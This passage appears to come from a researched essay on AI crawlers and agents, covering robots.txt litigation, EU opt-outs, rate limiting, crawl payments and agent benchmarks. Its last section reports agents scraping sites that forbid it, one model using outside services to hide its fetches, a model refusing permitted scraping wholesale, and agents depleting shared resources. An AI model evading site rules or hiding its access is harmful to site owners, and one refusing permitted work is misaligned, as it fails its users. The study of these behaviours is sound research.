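The main objection is that a few companies decide who may visit much of the web. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*, supports verified identities for agents but warns that a handful of identity providers could form a cartel. She wants simple registration and exemptions for small operators, and asks competition authorities to watch how platforms use these tools. Lee and Becker concede that their system may work only for those "who can afford to be identifiable".

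Site owners choose Cloudflare's service and can change the settings, as the company says in its defence, but the developer of a new search engine didn't choose Cloudflare and can't reach those sites without its approval or an exception from each owner. Many owners will also keep the default settings. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these decisions too, because it sells AI companies access to its customers' pages. Srinivasan replies to critics of verification that sites unable to recognize well-behaved agents will put their pages behind logins and paywalls, which would also shut out small developers.

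### What American courts have made of robots.txt

A site owner who can't block a program may sue its operator. In the United States, one possible basis is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, argued that OpenAI had done this when GPTBot allegedly ignored the robots.txt files on Ziff Davis's sites.

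A federal court in New York disagreed on 15 December 2025. It compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn (quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*, on Eric Goldman's blog). Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations that reputable crawlers obey the file by default and that OpenAI had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. Three days after the first ruling, Stein (2025) rejected the amendment in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reasoning that robots.txt keeps a bot out only if the bot's creator chooses to have it read and obey the file. The decision concerns only the DMCA, so it doesn't settle whether ignoring robots.txt could support a claim for trespass or breach of contract.

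Barriers that a program has to defeat have fared better in court. Reddit sued the scraping company SerpApi and Perplexity over Reddit posts taken from Google's search results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court found that tests meant to tell people from programs, and other systems that detect bots, can count as access controls even though people can freely read the same posts. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed some of Reddit's other claims. The main claims can proceed, but the judge did not decide whether the companies broke the law.

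Google has had less success against SerpApi. A California judge dismissed its first complaint because Google hadn't plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system had the copyright owners' authority (Law360, *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*). The judge dismissed an amended complaint in November 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, notes that the ruling didn't make the scraping lawful and that Google had until 30 November to try again. A company that protects other people's writing may therefore need to show more than a working barrier.

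A site can also sue scrapers for breaching its terms of service. When LinkedIn and the data company hiQ went to court, an appeals court held that scraping public profiles probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. LinkedIn still won on its contract claim, because hiQ had agreed to terms that banned scraping. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that courts usually enforce terms a visitor has accepted by clicking a button, but are reluctant to enforce terms linked at the bottom of a page unless the visitor knew or should have known of them.

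Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, argues that a bot that copies an entire site also copies its terms, so the bot's operator has actual notice of them. He would exempt non-profit scientific research. His argument would do little about a fetcher that opens a single page and never sees the terms.

An owner can also sue for trespass if a program damages or impairs a server. This is the legal claim closest to Koster's original concern, and it fits a robot that crashes a server better than a slow crawler collecting training data.

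### Amazon and the shopping agent

The most important ruling on agents so far concerns Comet, a Perplexity browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

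The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how the software works, which ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant takes screenshots of Amazon's pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, because the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant was "a tool, not a person", so Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA or the similar California law.

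Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers writing for retailers, call the decision an early and influential guide. It is also narrow, because the court didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon failed in September to get the ruling changed. The case continues in the lower court.

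Deterrence is difficult because liability might fall on the assistant's users. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, so it might have a claim against shoppers who use the assistant. But those shoppers are Amazon's customers, they didn't write the software, and suing them one at a time would cost far more than it recovered. In comments published in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Goldman, a law professor, says that Amazon had clearly stated its wishes and that the law might reasonably support them. Goldman also says that if every site's terms carried legal force, ordinary people could incur serious liability by visiting a site without checking whether they had permission.

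The ruling also gives developers a reason to run agents on their users' computers. A fetcher on a company's own servers contacts the site directly, so the company couldn't rely on the same argument about who gained access.

### Opt-outs in the European Union

EU law gives a machine-readable opt-out more force. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the copyright owner has reserved that use. For works online, the directive calls for a machine-readable reservation. An operator that copies pages despite a valid reservation loses this permission and may infringe copyright. Research organizations may still mine the works for scientific purposes.

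Courts have been strict about the form in which publishers and websites reserve their rights. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam found that publishers had not validly reserved their rights against HowardsHome, a media-monitoring company. Their robots.txt files named several AI crawlers but not the company's. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against the photographer Robert Kneschke and for LAION, a non-profit that had collected links to images for AI training. The website with his picture had banned automated use in ordinary English, but the court held that he hadn't shown that this was machine-readable with the technology of 2021. The same ban might count as machine-readable today, since a language model can read it.

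The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, and it gave the European Commission the power to fine providers from August 2026. Companies that signed the accompanying voluntary code of practice in full promised that their crawlers would follow robots.txt. The legal requirement concerns copyright, so it doesn't make a crawl delay binding or determine whether a shopping agent may place an order.

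Contracts can restrict scraping in Europe too. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that European database law didn't prevent the airline Ryanair from restricting scraping through its website's terms, even if neither copyright nor the special right for databases protected its flight data. National law determines whether a visitor has accepted such terms.

### Should robots.txt become law?

Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, wants to stop this development. In his message *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* (2025), sent to the IETF's mailing list on AI preferences, he recalled that the file began as a way to keep robots from causing accidents, such as moving the camera on a website that showed a coffee pot. He wrote that adding AI preferences would turn the file into a tool for "monetizing the internet" and invite legislators to enforce it.

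His main argument is that the file often doesn't express the owner's policy. A technician may add a ban to deal with a temporary problem and never remove it. Kahle repeatedly asked a deputy librarian of the Library of Congress about a ban on part of the library's website that held public domain material. The ban contradicted the library's policy, but the deputy librarian couldn't get it removed. On sites that host many people's pages, the file also gives the platform control over material that others wrote. This happened to the artists whose hosting company disallowed AI crawlers for all of them, whether or not they agreed.

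Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, argue the opposite. They say that a site owner who publishes the file offers access on certain conditions, and that an operator accepts the offer by sending a robot to read the file and fetch pages. Automation doesn't change this, they argue, because a person chose to deploy the robot. They would also hold operators liable for negligence when robots cause harm by disregarding the file, since the older law of trespass covers too little. They think clear liability would deter harmful scraping and make the rules fairer.

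A contract requires each party to give something of value. A search engine sends readers to a site, but it is harder to identify what a training crawler gives in return. Chang and He respond that courts have treated access to a site's information as valuable in itself. A harder problem is that their theory of acceptance gives operators a reason never to check robots.txt, and many of the bots at Duke already didn't check it. Those operators might still be liable for negligence if courts decided that a careful operator would check the file.

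Liability would also make the stale bans Kahle objects to more harmful. An archive that now ignores an obviously mistaken ban might stay away from public domain works to avoid a lawsuit, while a large AI company could treat the occasional judgment as a business cost. Kahle's objection is weaker when an owner has told the operator directly what it wants, as Amazon told Perplexity, because the operator doesn't have to guess whether an old file still reflects the owner's policy.

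## Isolation and prices: doing without goodwill

Before a site can fairly block or sue an operator, it has to establish that the operator broke a rule. Owners can also set up a resource so that an operator's intentions matter much less. They can isolate users by dividing the resource so that one user's excess cannot reduce another's share, or they can charge a price so that whoever uses more pays more. Neither method is a punishment. Under isolation, an operator that sends ten times too many requests mostly delays itself. The owner has little reason to object to heavy use when the operator pays for it.

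### Fair queueing and token buckets

If all packets at a router wait in one queue, the sender that puts in the most packets gets the most capacity. Fair queueing makes each sender's excess pile up in a queue of its own:

1. The router keeps a queue for each sender and adds each arriving packet to its sender's queue.
2. It gives the packet a finish number, F = max(P, R) + L. P is the finish number of the sender's previous packet, and L is the new packet's length in bytes. R is how far the router would have got by now if it had sent one byte from every waiting queue in turn.
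3. Whenever the link is free, the router sends the packet with the lowest finish number.
4. When its memory is full, it discards packets from the longest queue.

Suppose two senders start when R is 0. One sends 1,500-byte packets, which get the finish numbers 1,500, 3,000 and so on. The other sends 500-byte packets, which get 500, 1,000, 1,500 and so on. The router sends three short packets for every long one, so each sender gets half the link. If the first sender speeds up tenfold, its extra packets get higher and higher numbers and wait, while the second sender keeps its half. A sender that has been idle can't make up the turns it missed, because the formula uses R whenever R is larger than P.

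A website can take turns among requests in the same way, but many use a simpler rate limit called a token bucket:

1. The server gives each client a bucket that holds up to b tokens, and adds r tokens per second until the bucket is full.
2. Each request uses up one token.
3. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request, usually with a 429, or makes it wait.

In t seconds, a client can make at most b + r × t requests. With a bucket of 20 tokens and a new token every 0.6 seconds, a client that has been idle can make 20 requests at once and then 100 a minute. The server can also take several tokens for a request that requires more work, such as a crawler's request for a page that hardly anyone reads.

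A token bucket limits a client even when the server has nothing else to do. It isolates clients from one another only if the server can handle all of them at their limits at once. If 50 clients may each make 100 requests a minute and the server can handle 1,000 in total, the server depends on most of them staying well below their limits. A single limit on total traffic, like the arXiv limit that refused even slow clients, protects the server but doesn't isolate clients.

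### One interface, three operators

Isolation also requires deciding who counts as one user. Suppose an interface can serve 1,000 requests a minute. Operator A runs 40 agents and wants 900 requests, B runs 8 and wants 400, and C runs 2 and wants 100.

| How the interface divides 1,000 requests | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per agent | 800 | 160 | 40 |
| Equal shares per agent, after A doubles its agents | 889 | 89 | 22 |
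| Max-min shares per operator, before or after A doubles | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Max-min shares per operator, with A posing as nine operators | 818 | 91 | 91 |

With equal shares per agent, each of the 50 agents gets 20 requests. If A starts 40 more agents to do the same work, each of the 90 agents gets about 11, and B and C lose almost half of what they had. A breaks no rule by doing this, since every agent keeps to its share.

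With max-min shares per operator, the number of agents an operator runs doesn't affect its share. An equal share would be 333 requests. C needs only 100, which leaves 450 each for the others. B gets the 400 it needs, and A gets the remaining 500. Fixed limits of 333 would give A 333, B 333 and C 100, and leave 234 requests unused.

The last row shows how A can still cheat. If it registers as nine operators that want 100 requests each, the interface has eleven apparent operators and gives each about 91. Isolation therefore needs a unit of account that nobody can easily multiply, which requires some form of identity. According to Briscoe, the designers of an influential version of fair queueing counted each pair of sender and receiver as one party, and admitted in 1989 that a sender could get more by faking transfers to many destinations.

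Signed requests help only if new identities are expensive. By posing as nine operators, A gains 318 requests a minute, or about 167 million a year if demand stays the same. If each of the eight extra identities needs only a new domain name at $10 a year, all eight cost $80 a year. Requiring a verified company registration or payment card would make extra identities harder to get, but it would also keep out more hobbyists.

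Equal shares per operator may not be fair either. A might serve a million people and C only one. The interface could give A several turns for each of C's, but A would then have a reason to exaggerate how many people it serves. If the interface sells larger shares instead, it doesn't have to check that number.

### Charging for congestion

In principle, a congestion price is zero when there is room for everyone and otherwise rises until demand fits the capacity. Suppose A would pay up to 1 cent each for 500 of its requests but only 0.1 cents each for the other 400, while B and C would pay up to 0.5 cents for each of theirs. If requests are free, the three operators want to send 1,400. At 0.2 cents, A drops the 400 it values least and the remaining 1,000 fit. A can't lower its bill by starting more agents or posing as nine operators, because every request costs the same whoever sends it.

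According to Briscoe, Kelly chose prices to make a system that would work among people who don't cooperate. A charge on each bit of data doesn't rely on names that anyone can invent. The network's owner can also use the price to decide when to expand. In a competitive market, the price should equal the cost of adding enough capacity to relieve the congestion, so users who pay it are in effect paying for the upgrade.

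The result depends on how much money people have. If A would pay 1 cent for each of its 900 requests, the price rises to 0.5 cents, A gets all 900, and B and C divide the remaining 100. Under Kelly's theory, this would be the best use of the interface, even if A is rich and C is a student.

In 1999 Kelly and a colleague proposed that networks charge customers for packets that routers had marked to warn of congestion. Briscoe reports that customers strongly resisted the idea because people dislike charges they can't predict. He preferred a flat monthly fee that covered a limited amount of congestion, with the network restricting the traffic of customers who exceeded the limit.

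Agents might make small charges more acceptable. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper argue in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Cloudflare, July 2026) that an agent can make thousands of tiny payments, whereas asking a person to approve each one would be an impossible burden. Even without having to approve each payment, a user may not know in advance how much a question will cost. At 1 cent per page, a research agent would spend $2 if it opened 200 pages and 5 cents if it opened five.

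### Pay per crawl

Websites that now charge crawlers are mostly charging for their content rather than for congestion, so a crawler pays the same at three in the morning as at the busiest hour.

Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. A site can let a crawler in free, block it or charge it. If the site charges, a crawler that hasn't agreed to pay gets status code 402, "Payment Required", with the price. If it agrees in its next request, it gets the page, and Cloudflare bills the crawler's operator and pays the site. Unlike Kelly's charge on bits, this scheme requires the crawler to identify itself. It has to register with Cloudflare and sign its requests, so that nobody else can crawl under its name and have its operator billed.

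It was unclear from the start whether anyone would pay. Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They've Struggled to Block* (2025) reports that an executive at Raptive, an advertising company that supported the scheme, said it wasn't obvious AI companies would. More than a year later, there appears to be no public figure for what sites have earned. Pay Per Crawl remains in closed beta, according to Rijo's *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (2026), and Cloudflare has not disclosed which crawlers pay or what share it keeps.

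At the minimum price of $0.001 a page, a million paid fetches bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare's share. News Corp's contract with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. To earn $50 million in a year at the minimum price, a publisher would have to sell 50 billion fetches. The large sums come from negotiated deals, which Rijo reports go mostly to the largest groups.

A price per fetch also gives AI companies a reason to store pages, which some already do for many users at once. If one copy bought for $0.001 serves 1,000 answers, the publisher earns a ten-thousandth of a cent per answer. Storing pages reduces the load on the publisher's servers, but also its income. Conroy explains in *Making AI search smarter* that Cloudflare is moving towards Pay Per Use because an AI company may crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and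 never use it.

A site can check a charge per fetch against its own logs, but it can't see how often somebody else uses a stored copy. Under Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), which entered beta on 30 September, AI companies report their own use. Charging per use is closer to what publishers want to sell than charging per fetch, but it again requires sites to trust the operator.

Operators seem willing to pay for information that saves them work. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, reports that OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed. OpenAI's crawler can then skip unchanged pages, which also reduces the load on the sites' servers. No one has to monitor OpenAI for this to work, because every skipped page saves the company money.

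### The x402 payment protocol

x402 is an open protocol that lets a program buy something from a server it has never dealt with before. The coinage is usually a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a dollar. As Lohe and colleagues describe it:

1. The program requests a page, some data or another service.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the kinds of money it accepts and where to send the payment.
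3. The program pays and repeats the request with proof of payment.
4. A third party, the facilitator, verifies the payment, and the server sends what the program asked for.

The buyer needs no account, because the payment itself entitles it to the goods. So if a server charges enough for each request, it matters less whether ten requests came from one operator or ten.

At the end of September, Grigera Naón reported in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (2026) that Cloudflare's system for charging through x402 was open only to selected American buyers and sellers, with wide release planned by early 2027. The first sellers named in Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) include the search company Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits, a social network for investors. They charge for tools and programming interfaces, so their sales are weak evidence of whether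 agents will pay to read ordinary web pages.

*Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives the total number of x402 payments on Base, the main blockchain for these payments, at the end of September 2026. (A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together.) The total is large, but a seller can inflate it by paying itself, and the facilitator usually covers the transaction fee.

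Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They used this test because automation and identical tiny amounts are normal for agents and don't prove that a payment is fake.

| Where the money went | Share of payments |
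|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or round a closed loop | 21.2% |
| To another wallet in a linked group | 63.8% |
| To a wallet with no known link to the payer | 15.0% |

The middle group may include honest bookkeeping by companies that hold wallets for many customers, but it isn't evidence of independent buyers. Ling and colleagues put genuine trade between $188,000 and $20.3 million, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. The lower figure counts only money that demonstrably reached a service they could name, while the upper figure includes everything they couldn't show to be manufactured. Of 811 recipients advertised in the main catalogue, only 249 had ever earned as much as $10.

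Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* gives a more favorable account, counting 109.6 million transactions worth $15.0 million by 21 April 2026, excluding those its researchers identified as tests or fakes. It covers several blockchains and seems to have excluded far fewer payments. The dollar figure falls within the range that Ling and colleagues consider possible, so the two differ mainly on how many of the payments are meaningful. Either way, the total is less than a third of what News Corp's contract with OpenAI is reportedly worth in a typical year.

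### Terms and prices in a file

Pay Per Crawl works only for sites that use Cloudflare. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, proposes a way for any server to publish its terms and enforce them itself. An invented file in this format might include:

```
Path: /recipes/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search allow
Purpose: archive allow
Purpose: train-ai charge 0.005 USD/request
```

In Chowdhury's prototype, a crawler signs each request along with a statement of its purpose. The server checks the signature, looks up the terms for that purpose and verifies any payment. It then either sends the page with a signed receipt or refuses. In tests on one machine, the prototype added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to a signed request, but nobody has tried it on real traffic.

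Under the file above, a training crawler can avoid the charge by not signing, because the site serves unsigned visitors free so that people can read its recipes. It can also sign and claim to be a search engine. Chowdhury acknowledges that the server can prove who stated a purpose, but not that the statement is true. Demanding signatures from everyone would shut out most human readers. Charging for public pages therefore still depends on detecting programs that pass for people, or on operators being honest.

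### Proof-of-work gates

Some sites require visitors' computers to do some computation instead of charging money. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this in 1992 to deter junk email. The best-known current version for websites is Anubis, which the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after crawlers overloaded Iaso's personal server. Many open-source projects have adopted it.

The server sends the visitor's browser a random text. A script in the page adds a number to the text and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of digits. The script tries new numbers until the string begins with enough zeros. With four zeros in base 16, this takes 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average. The server checks the answer with a single calculation, then gives the browser a pass that lasts for days.

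The puzzles burden ordinary readers more than crawlers. Suppose an old phone makes 100,000 attempts a second and a crawler's server makes 10 million. The phone needs about 0.7 seconds to get a pass, while the server could get passes for 10,000 sites in just over a minute. If the site requires two more zeros, the phone takes nearly three minutes and the server less than two seconds. Even at the original difficulty, someone who reads one page does all the work for that page, while a crawler that fetches 10,000 pages with one pass makes fewer than seven attempts per page. In 2004, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated that email puzzles hard enough to discourage spammers would be too hard for many legitimate senders.

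A site can improve this arrangement by giving each pass its own token bucket. A crawler then has to solve a new puzzle for each identity it uses to get an extra share. At the speeds above, that still takes very little time.

Where these gates keep crawlers out, the computation the puzzle requires may matter less than the need to run a script. AI fetchers that don't run scripts would fail even the easiest puzzle, and so would a person who has turned scripts off for privacy or uses a very simple browser. A crawler that controls a full browser would get through.

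### Archives, researchers and owners who don't want to sell

At $0.001 a page, an archive would pay $1 million to save a billion pages. A study that loads 640 pages from each of 10,000 sites would cost $6,400, which a large company would hardly notice but a doctoral student might be unable to pay. The same price would also burden users in poor countries more than users in rich ones.

Chowdhury replies that blunt bans already shut out archives and researchers, and that a site with separate terms for each purpose can admit them free while charging for training. This works well where the owner wants to make the exception and can tell who qualifies. It works less well for an archive like Common Crawl, whose copies AI companies also use. If the site admits the archive free, AI companies can train on the site's content without paying for it. If the site charges the archive the commercial price,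 the archive may have to stop collecting.

Charging can also create new legal duties. Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that a site that charges scrapers for access may face copyright and privacy problems. A forum that charges for its members' posts, for instance, may be selling writing it doesn't own. Airlines and shops may not want to sell access at all, because competitors could use the data to undercut their prices.

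Isolation does nothing for a site owner who objects to the copying itself. A crawler that keeps to 100 requests a minute never slows anyone else down, but it can still copy a 50,000-page site in less than nine hours.

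## What LLM agents do with rules and shared resources

A site owner who objects to any copying depends on programs to find and follow the site's rules. An LLM agent might be good at this because it can read a site's terms as a person would, without anyone writing code for each rule. But it can interpret a rule correctly and still not follow it.

### Reading a rule and keeping it

In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested agents on 1,895 of the world's most visited websites. They classed 1,626 sites as prohibiting scraping, in robots.txt or in the terms of service, and the other 269 as not prohibiting it. They asked agents built on six models to scrape each site's landing page, using a tool that could fetch up to five pages. They counted an agent as complying with a prohibition if it fetched nothing from the site except the rules.

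The researchers repeated the task with eight different prompts. Under four of them, the agents complied with this share of the prohibitions:

| Model | Plain request | Links to the rules | Text of the rules and a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
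| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

Finding a site's rules did little to make agents follow them. When the prompt included links to them, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83 per cent of the time, but it still scraped 86 per cent of the prohibited sites. Pasting the text of the rules into the prompt, with no instruction to obey them, raised compliance above 70 per cent for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini. The pasted text had much more effect than the fetched text, perhaps because models treat whatever the user supplies as part of the assignment.

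Imperial and colleagues examined a sample of 1,260 violations, and agents had given a reason for 535 of them. In almost 70 per cent of those 535, the agent noted that robots.txt allowed scraping and disregarded the terms of service. In another 18.5 per cent, it misread the terms as giving permission. Agents hardly ever argued that the terms weren't binding. These answers suggest poor interpretation more than defiance, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced its behaviour.

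The benchmark mostly tests compliance with contract terms, because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites prohibit scraping only in their terms of service. An agent that followed robots.txt perfectly and never read the terms would comply on the other 602, or 37 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored well below that even though it read every robots.txt file, so it seems to have disregarded many robots.txt bans too. Some of those bans may not have applied to it, because the researchers counted a file as prohibiting scraping if it named an AI crawler such as ClaudeBot, while their agents called themselves AcademicResearchBot. AI companies also dispute that robots.txt applies at all to fetching one page at a user's request.

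When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused to scrape 99.7 per cent of the sites that prohibited scraping and 98.5 per cent of the sites that didn't. It was therefore reacting to the instruction rather than to each site's rules, even though its 99.7 per cent looks like the best result in the table. The gap between an agent's refusal rates on prohibited sites and on other sites is a better sign of whether it is applying a rule. Claude's gap was about 1 percentage point when it was told to ignore the rules and 75 points when the researchers pasted the rules into the prompt.

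People did not do well by this measure either. The researchers asked 180 participants to decide whether to press a button that would scrape a site. With the plain request, people declined on 48.9 per cent of prohibited sites and 38.9 per cent of the others, a gap of 10 points. Their compliance with this request was far higher than that of any of the six models, although the paper's abstract describes it as comparable to the agents'. Much of the difference came from general caution. The button may have encouraged this by presenting refusal as a normal choice, whereas the agents received an order.

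GPT-5.2 also used outside services to fetch pages from 409 of the sites, mostly without having been blocked first. These services read a page on a program's behalf, so the site's log would record the service and not the agent.

### The fishing game and its successors

Serving a single landing page uses almost none of a popular website's capacity. Restraint matters more with a common-pool resource, which shrinks with each use and is hard to keep anyone from using. GovSim, published by Piatti and colleagues in 2024, is the best-known test of LLM agents with such a resource. In its fishing version, agents share a lake, privately decide how much to catch each round, and then talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity.

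Suppose five agents share a full lake of 100 units of fish. If each catches 10, the remaining 50 double to 100, and the agents can repeat this indefinitely. If one catches 20 while the others still catch 10, only 40 remain, which grow to 80. That agent gains 10 extra units immediately, but each agent can now take at most 8 without shrinking the stock further.

Most groups of agents failed to preserve the resource in the 2024 tests. They did better when the researchers explicitly told them what would happen if everyone caught more than a certain amount.

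Newer models still fail often. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave groups of five agents a similar lake for 12 rounds. Each agent needed 7 units a round to survive, so the group needed 35, and the lake could supply 50. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in 40 runs, and no agent starved in 52.5 per cent of the runs. When the lake's capacity shrank so that it could supply only just enough over the whole game, that figure fell to 5 per cent.

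In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that agents depleted a shared resource against their own interest. Four copies of one model each managed the electricity of one user. Even after using surplus stored during the day, each user was 2.75 kilowatt-hours short every night, so together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours from a shared reserve. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going and mentioned that heavy use could reduce future capacity. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

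When the reserve could refill by at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved it. When it could refill by at most 9.17, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The shortfall was at first 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round, or less than half a kilowatt-hour per agent. Each agent's user needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night, and the agents could have covered the shortfall by switching off some flexible demand.

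The researchers also calculated that purely self-interested users who gave enough weight to later rounds would preserve the reserve in every condition. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, but the experiment can't show whether the agents planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled or failed to coordinate. Longer reasoning helped Gemini considerably but didn't help the other two models.

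All these groups were small. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger ones by having three small models write strategies as computer code instead of playing each round. Its motivating example was a rate-limited interface shared by many people's assistants. The researchers asked for some strategies that favoured the group and some that were selfish, then simulated users who copied whichever model and attitude earned more.

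In a simulated common-pool game, groups of four ended up 91 per cent of the way from the worst possible total payoff to the best. Groups of 64 got only 15 per cent of the way, and about four fifths of their users had adopted selfish strategies. A few restrained players can make up an entire small group and do well enough for others to copy them. In a group of 64 this almost never happens, and one player's restraint hardly affects the resource. The simulation assumes that users care only about payoff and can't identify one another, so it shows where imitation would lead under those conditions, not how many real users would choose selfish agents.

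### Norms, punishment, reputation and leaders

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that many communities have preserved shared fisheries and pastures through monitoring, graduated penalties and rules they made themselves. Several research teams have given LLM agents similar institutions.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a fishing game in which agents weren't told how their actions affected their payoffs. After each catch, an agent could give up some of its own payoff to punish another, see how well some of the others were doing, and propose and vote on a norm in ordinary language. A run ended when the fish ran out or any agent starved, so fishing too little could also end a run.

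The researchers then removed parts of this system in tests of up to 50 rounds with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups whose agents voted on a norm but couldn't see their peers' results lasted 27.1 rounds on average. Groups that saw the results but had no vote lasted 17.6, and those with neither lasted 16.2. Seeing successful peers may have done some harm by leading agents to copy whoever was catching the most in the short term. Groups that started out selfish did especially well with the vote alone.

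The evidence on punishment is weaker. Cooperation collapsed faster when the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, but they tested this only in groups of simple rule-following programs. They didn't compare LLM agents with and without punishment, so the study can't show whether the threat of punishment deterred those agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2025 public goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which models built for extended reasoning became free-riders.

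Reputation has had clearer effects, though in different games. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that rated those they had dealt with, passed on gossip, and decided whom to deal with again. They played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of voluntary contributions and a trust-based investment game. Cooperation collapsed in all three games without the reputation system and survived with it. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off those that exploited others. Unlike people, the agents preferred to pass on praise rather than complaints.

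*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) notes that this system relied on the researchers including some altruistic agents from the start. The system also let agents stop dealing with a cheat, which they couldn't do if they all fished in the same lake.

Leaders were the subject of Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, who added elections to GovSim. Candidates with different personalities proposed policies, and the winner saw everyone's true catch and opened the discussion. Agents still decided privately how much to take. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents asked to be truthful, the results over six rounds were:

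| Leadership | Average rounds survived | Runs that lasted all six |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 1.9 | 0% |
| Permanent leader who tried to outdo the group | 1.1 | 0% |
| Elected leader | 4.5 | 63% |
| Permanent leader who valued the group's gain | 5.8 | 90% |

Across all the models and settings, groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as groups without leaders. Groups with a good permanent leader did even better in this test, so elections may help mainly by avoiding bad leaders. The agents usually voted for candidates who valued the group's gain.

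The comparison is somewhat unfair to the leaderless groups. In the groups with elections, half of the eight agents were candidates, and the researchers had told some of those candidates to care about the group. These agents also fished, and they typically took less than the sustainable amount, so some of the improvement may have come from their restraint, regardless of who won the vote.

### Laws that agents write for themselves

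Rehm let agents pass laws that the simulation carried out. After fishing, an agent could propose a law written as a short program, such as a limit on each agent's catch. Software tested the program and showed the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority approved, the law applied in every later round. This tests whether agents will agree to binding rules more than whether they follow voluntary ones.

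When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 75 per cent of runs with self-government, compared with 52.5 per cent without it. Outcomes differed in 15 matched pairs of runs, and self-government did better in 12 of them. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and after correction for that, the result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). When fish were scarce, laws made no significant difference to the number of runs without starvation.

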